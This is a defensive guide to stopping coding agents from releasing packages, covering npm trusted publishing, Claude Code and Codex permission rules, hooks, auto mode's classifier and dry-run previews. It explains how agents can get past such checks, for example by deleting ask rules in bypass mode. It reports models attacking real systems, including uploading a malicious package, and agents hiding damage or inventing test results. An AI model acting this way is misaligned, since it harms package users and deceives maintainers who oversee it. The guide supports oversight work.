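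The maintainers require a pull request (a proposed change that others can review) and one approval for every change to `main`. New commits cancel an earlier approval, so anything the agent adds after Marek has read the code needs a new one. Only Priya and Marek can create tags, and the `release` environment accepts only tags that begin with `v`.

The release workflow starts when someone creates such a tag. Tests and the build run in separate jobs, and only the last job can request an identity token:

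```
publish:
  needs: [test, build]
  runs-on: ubuntu-latest
  environment: release
  permissions:
    contents: read
    id-token: write
```

Its final command is `npm stage publish --ignore-scripts`. The `--ignore-scripts` option stops npm from running the project's own scripts while the job has the right to stage a release.

Priya then registers the workflow from her own account:

```
npm trust github date-tools \
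  --repo example-org/date-tools --file publish.yml \
  --env release --allow-stage-publish
```

She should do this when a release is ready, because the configuration expires if the first one doesn't succeed within 48 hours. Once it has worked, the maintainers disallow tokens in the package's settings, revoke the old ones and delete the `NPM_TOKEN` secret from GitHub. The rights are now as follows:

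| Credential or right | Agent | Priya and Marek | Release workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm login session | None | In their own accounts, when needed | None |
| npm publish token | None | None | None, only a credential that lasts minutes |
| GitHub credential | Deploy key for the fork | Their own logins | Read access to the project |
| Push to the project's branches | No | Yes, except `main` | No |
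| Merge into `main` | No | After the other person approves | No |
| Change workflow files | Only in the fork, as a proposal | Through the same review as other changes to `main` | No |
| Create a release tag | No | Yes | No |
| Stage a version | No | Yes, but they leave it to the workflow | Yes |
| Approve a staged version | No | Yes, with a security key | No |
| Change settings on GitHub or npm | No | Yes | No |

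To prepare version 2.5.0, the agent changes the version number, updates the changelog, runs the tests and pushes a branch to the fork. Priya opens a pull request from it. Marek reviews the pull request, especially any workflow files and the scripts in `package.json`, since the build job runs those. After the merge, Priya creates the tag `v2.5.0` from her own account. The workflow stages the package, and Marek inspects and approves it.

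If Priya tells the agent to "ship it" and it takes this literally, `npm publish` fails because it has no npm login, and pushing a tag to the project fails because the deploy key doesn't work there. The agent can still push a tag to the fork, but that can't release anything on npm.

The project's workflows must also be safe to run on the agent's pull requests. GitHub's `pull_request_target` event lets a pull request from a fork start a workflow with the main repository's permissions. If that workflow runs the proposed code, the agent's code can access the project's secrets. GitHub has said it will block this event by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026. Priya and Marek should check that none of their workflows use it and that nobody has made an exception to the block.

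The arrangement is inconvenient when one of them is away. Priya can't approve her own pull request, so if Marek is away, an urgent security fix would have to wait for him. As an administrator, she can suspend the review rule, merge the fix and turn the rule back on. She should do this from her own account and leave the agent's access as it is.

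## How to write permission rules for sudo and publish commands

Priya and Marek's agent can't release anything, even if its harness permits it. Many developers restrict their agents less. For example, a solo maintainer of a small package may start the agent under their own account an hour after a release, while still logged in to npm. A permission rule can then require a person to approve the next release.

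### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code has allow rules, which let a matching command run without approval, ask rules, which ask the user for approval, and deny rules, which block the command. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches.

Anthropic points out that a more specific rule gets no priority. If a developer denies `sudo` but allows `sudo apt-get update`, Claude Code still blocks the update because it checks the deny rule first. An exception can therefore only make a broader rule stricter. A developer can allow all npm commands and still require approval for `npm publish`. But if they require approval for `npm publish`, they can't exempt `npm publish --dry-run`, because the ask rule matches the dry run too.

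If no rule matches a command, the permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts for most commands that do more than read files. In auto mode, a classifier reviews them, and `bypassPermissions` mode runs nearly everything without a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that deny rules apply in every mode and that no mode automatically approves a command matching an ask rule. In an unattended run that skips prompts, Claude Code denies commands that match an ask rule. Denying them is safer than sending an automatic reply, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes took such replies as approval.

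### A small rule set

These rules deny `sudo`, require approval for publishing and allow a preview of the package:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Bash(sudo *)"
    ],
    "ask": [
      "Bash(npm publish *)",
      "Bash(npm stage publish *)",
      "Bash(cargo publish *)",
      "Bash(twine upload *)",
      "Bash(gem push *)"
    ],
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm pack --dry-run)",
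      "Bash(cargo package --list)"
    ]
  }
}
```

In the deny line, `Bash` is the shell tool and the asterisk stands for any text. The pattern matches `sudo` alone or with anything after it. The space before the asterisk prevents it from matching other programs whose names start with the same letters, such as `sudoku`. Denying `sudo` makes more sense than asking for approval, because the agent's account shouldn't have root and a person who needs it can use their own terminal. The line can be omitted in a disposable container where root is harmless.

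**The ask lines** cover the usual publish commands for four languages. `cargo publish` releases a Rust package, `twine upload` sends a Python package to PyPI, and `gem push` publishes a Ruby gem. A line for a tool the project doesn't use never causes a prompt, so there is little reason to leave it out. Teams that use pnpm, Poetry or uv should add `pnpm publish`, `poetry publish` or `uv publish`. Maintainers who already approve each staged version on npm can drop the `npm stage publish` line. If a push can start a release, `git push` needs a line as well.

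**The allow lines** contain two commands that list the files a package would include, without uploading anything. The ask rules don't match these commands because neither starts with the words of a publish command. The lines have no asterisk, so each permits only that exact command. Twine and gem have no dry run for uploads, so they have no allow line. A developer who prefers `npm publish --dry-run` can approve the prompt it triggers, which adds a few seconds to each release.

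Claude Code checks each part of a chained command against the rules. `npm test && npm publish` triggers a prompt because `npm publish` matches an ask rule. Allow rules approve a chain only if every part qualifies. Choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt creates an allow rule, which can't override an ask rule.

To test the setup, the developer can ask the agent to run `sudo -n true` and then `npm publish --dry-run`. Claude Code should block the first command and prompt for approval before running the second. Even if the ask rule is missing or misspelled, the dry run uploads nothing. The `/permissions` command lists every active rule and the file it came from.

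### Where to store the rules

Claude Code reads rules from several places:

| Location | Applies to | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` in the project | Everyone who works on the project | Anyone who can change the repository |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project | One developer in that project | The developer, including through "don't ask again" |
| `~/.claude/settings.json` | One user account, in all projects | Any program running under that account |
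| Managed settings | A whole machine or organisation | An administrator |

For most settings, a project's file overrides the user's, but Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges permission rules from all locations. A deny rule in any file therefore overrides an allow rule in any other. If someone downloads a project whose settings allow `sudo`, a deny rule in their own settings still blocks it. A project's deny and ask rules apply immediately, but its allow rules have no effect until the user agrees to trust the folder.

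The agent might also edit the rules, since it runs under the account that owns the user's settings file. Claude Code protects its own settings folder in auto mode by sending changes there to the classifier, even if an allow rule covers them, but in `bypassPermissions` mode nothing stops them. An agent in that mode could delete the ask rules from the user's file and then publish.

Managed settings prevent this. On Linux they can go in `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json`, which root owns, so an agent without administrator rights can't change it. A developer working alone can create this file too, and it is the best place for the deny and ask lines above.

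By default, the managed file also prevents mods, which are add-ons that can answer permission checks, from overriding deny rules. Anthropic warns that on a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an installed mod can approve a command that a deny rule would block.

A company can also set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every file except the managed settings. This stops developers from adding broad allow rules, but it also discards a project's own stricter rules, so the managed list has to be complete.

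### The same rules in Codex

Codex calls the three outcomes `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`. If several rules match, the strictest wins, so a general rule for `npm publish` catches the dry run here too. OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes the feature as experimental, gives the syntax for a file such as `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["sudo"],
    decision = "forbidden",
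    justification = "No root access. Name the missing package and stop.",
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = [["npm", "pnpm", "cargo"], "publish"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["npm publish", "cargo publish --dry-run"],
    not_match = ["npm pack --dry-run"],
)
prefix_rule(pattern = ["twine", "upload"], decision = "prompt")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["gem", "push"], decision = "prompt")
```

The inner brackets list alternatives, so the second rule covers three programs. Codex may show the `justification` text when it rejects a command. Codex checks the `match` and `not_match` examples when it loads the file, which catches a mistyped pattern before the rule is used.

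An allow rule permits more in Codex than in Claude Code. Codex's rules control which commands may run outside its sandbox, so `allow` lets a command run without the sandbox as well as without a prompt. The Codex version therefore has no line for `npm pack --dry-run`, which needs no network and can usually run inside the sandbox.

Codex loads a project's rules only if the user trusts the project, and they can't loosen a `forbidden` rule in the user's file because the strictest match wins. Administrators can enforce restrictive rules through a separate file, `requirements.toml`. Codex also has a command that tests a rule without running anything:

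```
codex execpolicy check --pretty \
  --rules ~/.codex/rules/default.rules \
  -- npm publish
```

The output should show the decision `prompt`.

### Hooks

Besides blocking a command, the scripts called hooks can force a prompt or approve it. Claude Code's `PreToolUse` hooks receive the full text of each command before it runs. A hook can therefore make the distinction that the ask rule can't, between `npm publish` and its dry run:

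```
#!/bin/sh
cmd=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
case "$cmd" in
  "npm publish --dry-run") decision=allow ;;
  *"npm publish"*)         decision=ask ;;
  *)                       exit 0 ;;
esac
printf '{"hookSpecificOutput": {"hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
  "permissionDecision": "%s"}}\n' "$decision"
```

The script extracts the command with `jq`, a program for reading structured data. If the command is exactly the dry run, the script approves it. Any other command containing `npm publish` triggers a prompt. For all other commands, the script returns no decision, so the ordinary rules apply. The exact match is important because a script that approved any command containing `--dry-run` would also approve whatever else was on the same line.

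The hook only works if the developer removes `Bash(npm publish *)` from the ask list, because Anthropic says a matching ask rule prompts even when a hook has approved the command. Removing the rule gives up some protection, since Anthropic's list of actions that no mode approves automatically includes ask rules but not prompts from hooks. The hook's script can also fail, for instance because `jq` isn't installed, and Claude Code then continues as if the hook weren't there. For a package that releases every few weeks, the plain ask rule is the better choice.

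Hooks are more useful for stricter checks. A hook that exits with code 2 blocks the command before Claude Code evaluates any allow rule, so a team could use one to reject a release from any branch except `main`. The hook's script should be in a folder the agent can't change. Managed settings are again the safest place to register the hook, because a project's settings can override the user's choice about whether hooks run.

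### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier model that checks each command in context. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user had chosen another. Anthropic's documentation lists Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise plans, API keys and non-interactive runs.

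Each action passes through up to three stages:

1. Claude Code applies the permission rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule usually approves it.
2. Claude Code approves actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as `Bash(*)` or `Bash(python*)`. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply, and the broad rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

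The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's instruction file, but not the agent's explanations or the output of most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for this: the agent can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and a malicious web page can't give the classifier instructions directly. However, the classifier also can't use facts that appear only in a command's output.

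By default, the classifier blocks force pushes, production deployments, scripts that are downloaded and run immediately, and merges of pull requests that no person has approved. The published list doesn't mention `sudo`, and it mentions package publishing only in connection with sensitive content. The classifier may still stop an unrequested release, because Anthropic designed it to block actions that go beyond the request. The deny and ask rules are certain to stop the commands they match. A rule for `git push` is especially useful, since auto mode normally allows pushes to any branch of the current repository.

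A specific request from the user overrides most of the default blocks. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. By the same logic, "ship it" shouldn't authorise `npm publish`. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorisation.

A user can add a block that no request overrides:

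```
{
  "autoMode": {
    "hard_deny": [
      "$defaults",
      "Publishing a package to a public registry by any means"
    ]
  }
}
```

The entry is in plain English because the classifier receives it as an instruction. `"$defaults"` keeps the built-in entries, and omitting it would remove the standard block on sending private data elsewhere. Claude Code still applies the ask rules before the classifier, so a person can approve an ordinary `npm publish`, while the classifier should block a release by any other route. Claude Code ignores this section in a project's own settings files because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

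The classifier also applies limits that the user sets in conversation, such as "don't publish anything today". It rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code summarises a long session to save space. Summarising doesn't remove a deny rule.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is notified and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. In non-interactive mode, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

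### Do people catch more than the classifier?

Anthropic introduced auto mode because of approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that is weak evidence of fatigue on its own, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. A controlled study gives better evidence of approval fatigue.

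Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

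| Result | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers rejected the command | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode blocked it | 937 | 89% |
| Only auto mode stopped it | 800 | 76% |
| Only the tester stopped it | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither stopped it | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rejection rate didn't change with session length.

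Anthropic measured its own product and benefits commercially if agents run longer without interruption. The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers with their own code and credentials at stake, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. But the gap is so large that these problems seem unlikely to reverse the result. Low stakes alone also don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

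The study doesn't show how people respond to an ask rule that produces one prompt a week. They may respond better to it, because they only have to know whether they meant to release a package. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests they read some requests.

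Anthropic's other tests of the classifier had less favorable results. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic called auto mode a clear improvement on having no checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, which the study suggests few people do for long.

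The results were more uneven when Anthropic replayed three of the 2026 incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises. Auto mode would have denied 66% of the actions by Mythos 5, which uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, 55% of those by Opus 4.7, and 7% of those by an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked like a normal exercise, which the classifier is instructed to permit.

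These percentages don't directly measure harm prevented, since a single missed action can do the damage. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these tests. It expects that repeated blocks would have alerted the user, but the user would then face a permission prompt, and most testers in the study approved prompts of that kind.

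### How many prompts are too many?

If an agent runs 200 commands in a session and the harness prompts for each one, a user who takes five seconds per answer spends about 17 minutes approving commands. Suppose the 150th command is an unwanted `npm publish`. By then, the user would catch it about one time in 20, if the rate from the study held.

With the sample rules and auto mode, the user gets one prompt and might spend 30 seconds on it because it is the only one. The classifier might also block one harmless command, going by its 0.4% error rate, and the agent would have to find another way. With no rules and no prompts, the user spends no time on approvals, but the release goes out and may take hours to deal with, as Cline's did.

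The difference is larger over many sessions. If one session in 100 contains an unwanted release, prompting for everything would take about 556 hours of approvals for each release it prevented. With the ask rule, even a person who caught only 17% of unwanted releases would prevent one for every six prompts about unwanted releases. Reading those six prompts would take three minutes, plus 30 seconds for each release the person did want. This comparison ignores other mistakes that the extra prompts might catch, but they would have to be very common to justify 556 hours.

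Too many prompts also lead people to remove the protection. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that were nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. For prompts to work, developers should save them for the few commands they can't undo.

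### Why the rules aren't enough

A rule matches the text of a command, so it can miss other commands that have the same effect. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The classifier can catch some of the commands that rules miss because it evaluates what a command would do, but it also makes mistakes.

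Permission rules therefore supplement the removal of rights but don't replace it. They are most valuable where some rights have to remain, such as in a maintainer's own session on release day. The ask rule gives the maintainer a chance to stop a release they didn't intend.

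## How to use a dry run before the real command

An approval prompt for `npm publish` shows the maintainer the command but not the package, so they may approve a release they want without knowing that it contains a file of passwords. Adding `--dry-run` shows them part of what's missing, because npm then packs the project and lists the package's files without uploading anything.

### What npm's dry run prints

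For version 2.5.0 of the invented package `date-tools`, the output would look roughly like this:

```
npm notice date-tools@2.5.0
npm notice Tarball Contents
npm notice 1.1kB LICENSE
npm notice 2.3kB README.md
npm notice 14.2kB dist/index.js
npm notice 800B package.json
npm notice Tarball Details
npm notice package size: 5.8 kB
npm notice unpacked size: 18.4 kB
npm notice total files: 4
npm notice Publishing to https://registry.npmjs.org/ with tag latest and default access (dry-run)
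+ date-tools@2.5.0
```

The most useful part of the output is the list of files in the tarball, the compressed archive that users download. The line that begins "Publishing to" gives the registry and the label, so a maintainer can notice that a company's internal package would go to the public registry. The last line is easy to misread, because npm prints the same `+ date-tools@2.5.0` after a real release. An agent that reads only the end of the output could report that it has published the package.

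Debian's copy of *publish.js* from npm 9.2.0 shows that a dry run and a real release both read the manifest, build the archive and look for a credential in npm's configuration. A missing credential stops a real release but only produces a warning in a dry run. The dry run also skips the upload, so the registry doesn't check the credential or decide whether to accept the package.

The dry run works without a login. Version 7.3.0 began to require one, but npm fixed this after dr-js (2020), in *[BUG] v7.3.0 publish --dry-run will require login*, objected that previews should also work on build servers that have no login. An agent without publishing rights can therefore prepare a preview for a maintainer to read.

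| Question | Does the dry run answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which files will users receive? | Yes, by name and size, but not what is in them |
| Which registry and label will npm use? | Yes |
| Does the credential work? | No, it only warns if there is none |
| Does the account own the package's name? | No |
| Is the version number free? | Partly, in recent versions of npm |
| Will the registry accept the upload? | No |
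| Does the package work after installation? | No |

The version number is a partial exception because npm 11 added a check against the versions already in the registry. Snyk's *Releases*, a copy of npm's release notes, lists several refinements to this check from January 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Fail build if a dry run publish fails* describes adding the dry run to an automated build, which then fails until someone raises the version number. The check may miss a number that an owner published and later removed, which the registry rejects only at the upload.

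According to npm, `--dry-run` has no effect on some commands, such as `npm dist-tag` and `npm owner`. If an agent runs `npm dist-tag add date-tools@2.4.1 latest --dry-run`, the command still moves the `latest` label to version 2.4.1. `npm deprecate` gained the option in npm 11.1.0, so an older version would probably ignore it and put the deprecation warning on the real package.

### Scripts that run during a preview

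A project can attach its own commands to a release. According to npm's *scripts*, `npm publish` runs `prepublishOnly`, `prepack`, `prepare`, `postpack`, `publish` and `postpublish`, in that order. Projects typically use the early scripts to compile code or run tests, and `postpublish` to announce the release or push a Git tag.

In npm 9.2.0, a dry run also runs `prepublishOnly`, `publish` and `postpublish`. npm's *fix* (2026) shows that the publish command still called all three in June 2026, but it concerns which shell runs them and doesn't mention dry runs. An older edition of npm's documentation stated that `prepare` doesn't run during a dry run, but the page for version 11 omits that line. It is safest to assume that every script runs. A maintainer can test their own version by temporarily setting `postpublish` to `echo postpublish ran` and looking for that text in a dry run's output.

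These scripts can do damage during a dry run. *[BUG] Unexpected behavior with publish dry-run* (FStefanni, 2022) reports that a dry run started a `prepublishOnly` script that deleted `node_modules`, the folder of installed dependencies. npm labelled this a bug and later closed the report as fixed, but version 9.2.0, released after the report, still ran the script. A similar bug in npm's own code made `npm ci --dry-run` delete `node_modules` until npm added a check for the option.

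A dry run of `npm publish` could start a real release through a `postpublish` script. Suppose the script runs `git push --follow-tags`, and the project's build server releases the package whenever a new version tag arrives. If the tag already exists on the developer's machine, the dry run could push it and trigger the release.

Adding `--ignore-scripts` to `npm publish --dry-run` stops the preview from running the package's scripts. It also skips the build, so the file list may omit compiled files or show old ones. As a compromise, `npm pack --dry-run` runs the packing scripts but not `prepublishOnly`, `publish` or `postpublish`. An agent that can edit `package.json` can put any command in the packing scripts, so a rule that allows this preview also lets the agent run any command.

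### The Claude Code source map

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map inside. Developers usually compress JavaScript before publishing it, which makes it hard to read. A source map links the compressed code to the original so that they can trace errors. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file that day, and that people had copied the complete source code to GitHub within hours.

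According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) gives the total as 512,000 lines. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". So the mistake was a person's rather than an agent's, but npm chooses which files to publish in the same way when an agent runs the command.

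*Situation Summary*, an unsigned account of the leak, gives the size of the map as 59.8 MB. A preview would have contained a line like this one, in which the file name is illustrative:

```
npm notice 59.8MB cli.js.map
```

The dry run would still have finished without an error, because npm accepts source maps, which many packages include deliberately. Copes's *Package foundations* tells maintainers to expect them in the file list. Somebody would therefore have had to read the source map's line in the list and know that Anthropic kept this program's source code private. The file's size was the best clue for a reader who didn't know that.

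*Situation Summary* also claims that the same packaging failure happened on Claude Code's launch day in February 2025. If so, Anthropic already knew of the risk, and a check in the release script would have been more reliable than someone's memory. One line in the script can stop the release if the package contains a file ending in `.map`, but it won't catch other unwanted files.

### Credentials in agent settings files

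Coding agents can themselves create files that contain credentials. When a user permanently approves a command in Claude Code, it saves the exact text, including any password, in `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project folder. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, explains that this happens when a key appears at the start of a command, as in `API_KEY="abc123" node deploy.js`. He recommends setting the key in the shell beforehand and approving only `node deploy.js`. This keeps the key out of the file, although the agent can still read it from its environment.

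Lakera, an AI security company, checked about 46,500 new or updated npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. About one in 13 of those files (33 files, from 30 packages) contained credentials, including GitHub tokens, npm publish tokens, and an npm username and password in plain text.

The 30 packages are about one in 1,550 of those Lakera checked. The rate must be higher among projects that use Claude Code, but Lakera doesn't report how many of the packages came from such projects. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) adds that secret scanners often miss these credentials because they are inside saved shell commands in a settings file.

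Listing a folder in `.gitignore` may not keep it out of an npm package, because npm follows that file only if there is no `.npmignore` beside it. Suppose a developer has listed `.claude/` in `.gitignore`, and a colleague later creates an `.npmignore` to leave out some test data. npm then stops following `.gitignore` and includes the settings in `.claude/` in the package.

It is safer to list what should go into the package, using the `files` entry in `package.json`:

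```
"files": ["dist"]
```

npm then packs the `dist` folder and a few files that it always includes, such as the manifest, the README and the licence. Hidden settings files stay out even if the developer has never heard of them. The entry wouldn't stop a source map that the build writes into `dist`, so someone still has to look at the list.

A maintainer can also check an old release by running `npm pack date-tools@2.4.3 --dry-run`, which lists the files that users of that release have already received. If a settings file is among them, the maintainer should open it and replace every credential it contains.

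### Build once, approve and publish the same archive

A dry run builds an archive and throws it away, then the real command builds another. If the agent edits a file in between, or the build downloads something that has changed, users receive a package that nobody has previewed. The maintainer can avoid this by building a single archive and publishing that file.

1. **Build the archive.** This should happen in a fresh copy of the reviewed commit, so that stray files from the agent's working folder can't get in. It should also happen in an account or container without publishing rights, because the build runs scripts that the agent may have edited.

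   ```
   npm ci
   npm run prepublishOnly --if-present
   npm pack
   ```

The middle line is necessary because `npm pack` doesn't run `prepublishOnly`. Without that line, a project that compiles its code in that script would get an archive with missing or outdated compiled code. If the script does anything besides building and testing, the maintainer should run only the build and test steps.

2. **Copy the archive to the maintainer's account and list its contents.** The agent can't replace the file there.

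   ```
   tar -tvzf date-tools-2.5.0.tgz
   ```

3. **Compare it with the last release.** These commands download version 2.4.3, unpack both archives and report which files differ:

   ```
   npm pack date-tools@2.4.3
   mkdir old new
   tar -xzf date-tools-2.4.3.tgz -C old
   tar -xzf date-tools-2.5.0.tgz -C new
   diff -rq old new
   ```

   An unexpected source map would appear as `Only in new/package/dist: index.js.map`. Without the `q`, `diff` also prints the changed lines.

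4. **Record the archive's hash.** A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single byte produces a different one.

   ```
   openssl dgst -sha512 -binary date-tools-2.5.0.tgz | openssl base64 -A
   ```

5. **Have a person approve it.** The approval should contain the version and the hash, so that it applies to this archive and not to whatever the project folder contains later.

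6. **Publish that archive.** The maintainer computes the hash again, compares it with the approved one and runs:

   ```
   npm publish ./date-tools-2.5.0.tgz
   npm view date-tools@2.5.0 dist.integrity
   ```

   The last command prints the hash that npm recorded for the upload. After the prefix `sha512-`, it should match the approved one.

In npm 9.2.0, the `prepublishOnly`, `publish` and `postpublish` scripts run only when the user publishes a folder, not a finished archive. A final `npm publish ./date-tools-2.5.0.tgz --dry-run` therefore shows the registry and the label without running any of them. If the project relies on `postpublish` to push a tag, someone has to push it by hand when publishing the archive.

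The hash matters most when approval and publication happen on different machines or hours apart. For a maintainer who does both within five minutes in an account the agent can't use, the comparison with the last release is more valuable. A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed, so a malicious archive can pass the check. The comparison is hard to read if the package contains minified code, because a small edit can change one enormous line. In that case, the reviewer should compare the source code of the two versions and use the archive comparison mainly to find added or missing files.

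Staged publishing ties approval to an uploaded version in a similar way, but npm holds the archive on its servers until it is approved. np, a tool that automates npm releases, can use the same queue through its `stage` option, which is off by default. When the option is on, np uploads the version and prints the command for approving it.

### Previews in other tools

Other tools use "dry run" for different checks. Some run only on the local machine, while others send the change to the server that would carry it out.

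| Preview | What it reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `npm publish --dry-run` | Files, registry and label | Whether the registry would accept the package |
| `apt-get --simulate install` | Packages it would add, upgrade or remove | What their installation scripts would do as root |
| `git push --dry-run` | Branches and tags it would update | The server's own rules, and any jobs the push would start |
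| `terraform plan -out=FILE` | Cloud resources it would create, change or delete | Errors that appear only when the cloud provider makes the change |
| `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` | Whether the cluster would accept the new settings | Whether the program would start and work |
| `sudo -l` | Commands the account may run | Everything those commands would do |

`apt-get --simulate` doesn't need root, so an agent without `sudo` can run `apt-get --simulate install libpq-dev` and include the output when it reports that the library is missing. The person who installs it can then see whether the installation would remove or upgrade anything else. The simulation uses the package lists already on the machine and doesn't lock them, so the real installation may differ if the lists are old or another installation is under way.

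Git contacts the server during a dry run but doesn't send the update. GitHub's branch and tag rules apply only to a real push, so a push can fail even after its dry run succeeds. The earlier test of whether an agent can create a release tag therefore used a real push of a tag with a harmless name.

Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers and databases from configuration files, links the preview to the action most closely. `terraform plan -out=release.tfplan` saves the proposed changes, and `terraform apply release.tfplan` carries them out. Terraform rejects the plan as out of date if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since the preview, but it can miss a change that someone made directly on the cloud provider's website. Applying a saved plan doesn't prompt for approval, so the person has to read the plan before the second command runs.

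Kubernetes runs containers across a group of servers, called a cluster, and `kubectl` is the command that controls it. With `--dry-run=server`, the cluster checks the user's permissions and the new settings as it would for a real change, then discards the result. With `--dry-run=client`, kubectl doesn't submit the change, so the cluster's checks don't run. npm has no equivalent of `--dry-run=server`, so its preview can't show whether a release would succeed.

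Sudo has no general dry run because it has no information about what the program it starts will do. Adding a command to `sudo -l`, as in `sudo -l apt-get install tree`, shows whether sudo would permit that command, but not which files the command would change.

Any preview has to come from the program that sudo would start. For example, `make -n install` prints the commands that `sudo make install` would run. Some lines in a Makefile run even with `-n`, so a person should run the preview without `sudo` and, if the agent has edited the Makefile, from an account that holds no credentials.

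For a program with no preview, a disposable container can help. These commands install a library inside a container, list every file that the installation added, changed or deleted, and remove the container:

```
docker run --name trial python:3.13-slim \
  sh -c "apt-get update && apt-get install -y libpq-dev"
docker diff trial
docker rm trial
```

The list can be long, but changes under `/etc`, where Linux keeps system settings, are worth reading. The result is only a guide to what would happen on the real machine, which may have different software and settings.

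### Getting someone to read the preview

A correct preview helps little if the person sees only the agent's summary of it. Zhong and colleagues examined how agents reacted after damaging or leaking files. In 68% of the reports with a known reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it made false claims, such as invented test results. Immediately after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred.

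These were reactions to completed commands, not summaries of dry runs, and people are more likely to report an agent that conceals damage. The reactions are still a good reason for the maintainer to run `tar` and `diff` in their own terminal. The agent can explain why a file is in the package, but the maintainer should get the list of files directly from the program.

People may also approve a preview without reading it, as the testers in Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands. A package with 400 files produces at least 400 lines, nearly all of them the same as last time. It helps to save the expected list of files and show the person only what has changed:

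```
tar -tzf date-tools-2.5.0.tgz | sort | diff expected-files.txt -
```

If the list matches `expected-files.txt`, the command prints nothing. A new source map or settings file produces a single line. The maintainer should keep `expected-files.txt` where the agent can't edit it, or review every change to it. The check compares only names, so it can't detect a password added to a file already on the list.

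### Letting the agent work on a staged copy

Another approach is to let the command run on a copy and review what it did. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that does this for everything an agent changes on disk. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. The agent's commands read the edited version, while the rest of the computer still uses the original. At the end, the user reviews the changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them, and the agent can't commit them itself.

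YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can go back to them if abandoning them was a mistake.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so by default YoloFS blocks access to files in the user's home directory until the user allows or denies it. The prompt names the file and the operation, such as reading `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, instead of showing a shell command. The user can save the answer as a rule for that file. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

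The researchers tested this with 11 commands that had hidden destructive effects, including a code formatter that deleted documentation. They used Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and did not tell the agent to look for damage. With YoloFS, the agent detected the problem and restored the files in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one, it found that a code style checker had deleted two files, identified this as unusual and went back to the previous snapshot.

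Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the remaining one. Codex asked to run the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompt showed only the command, not what it would delete.

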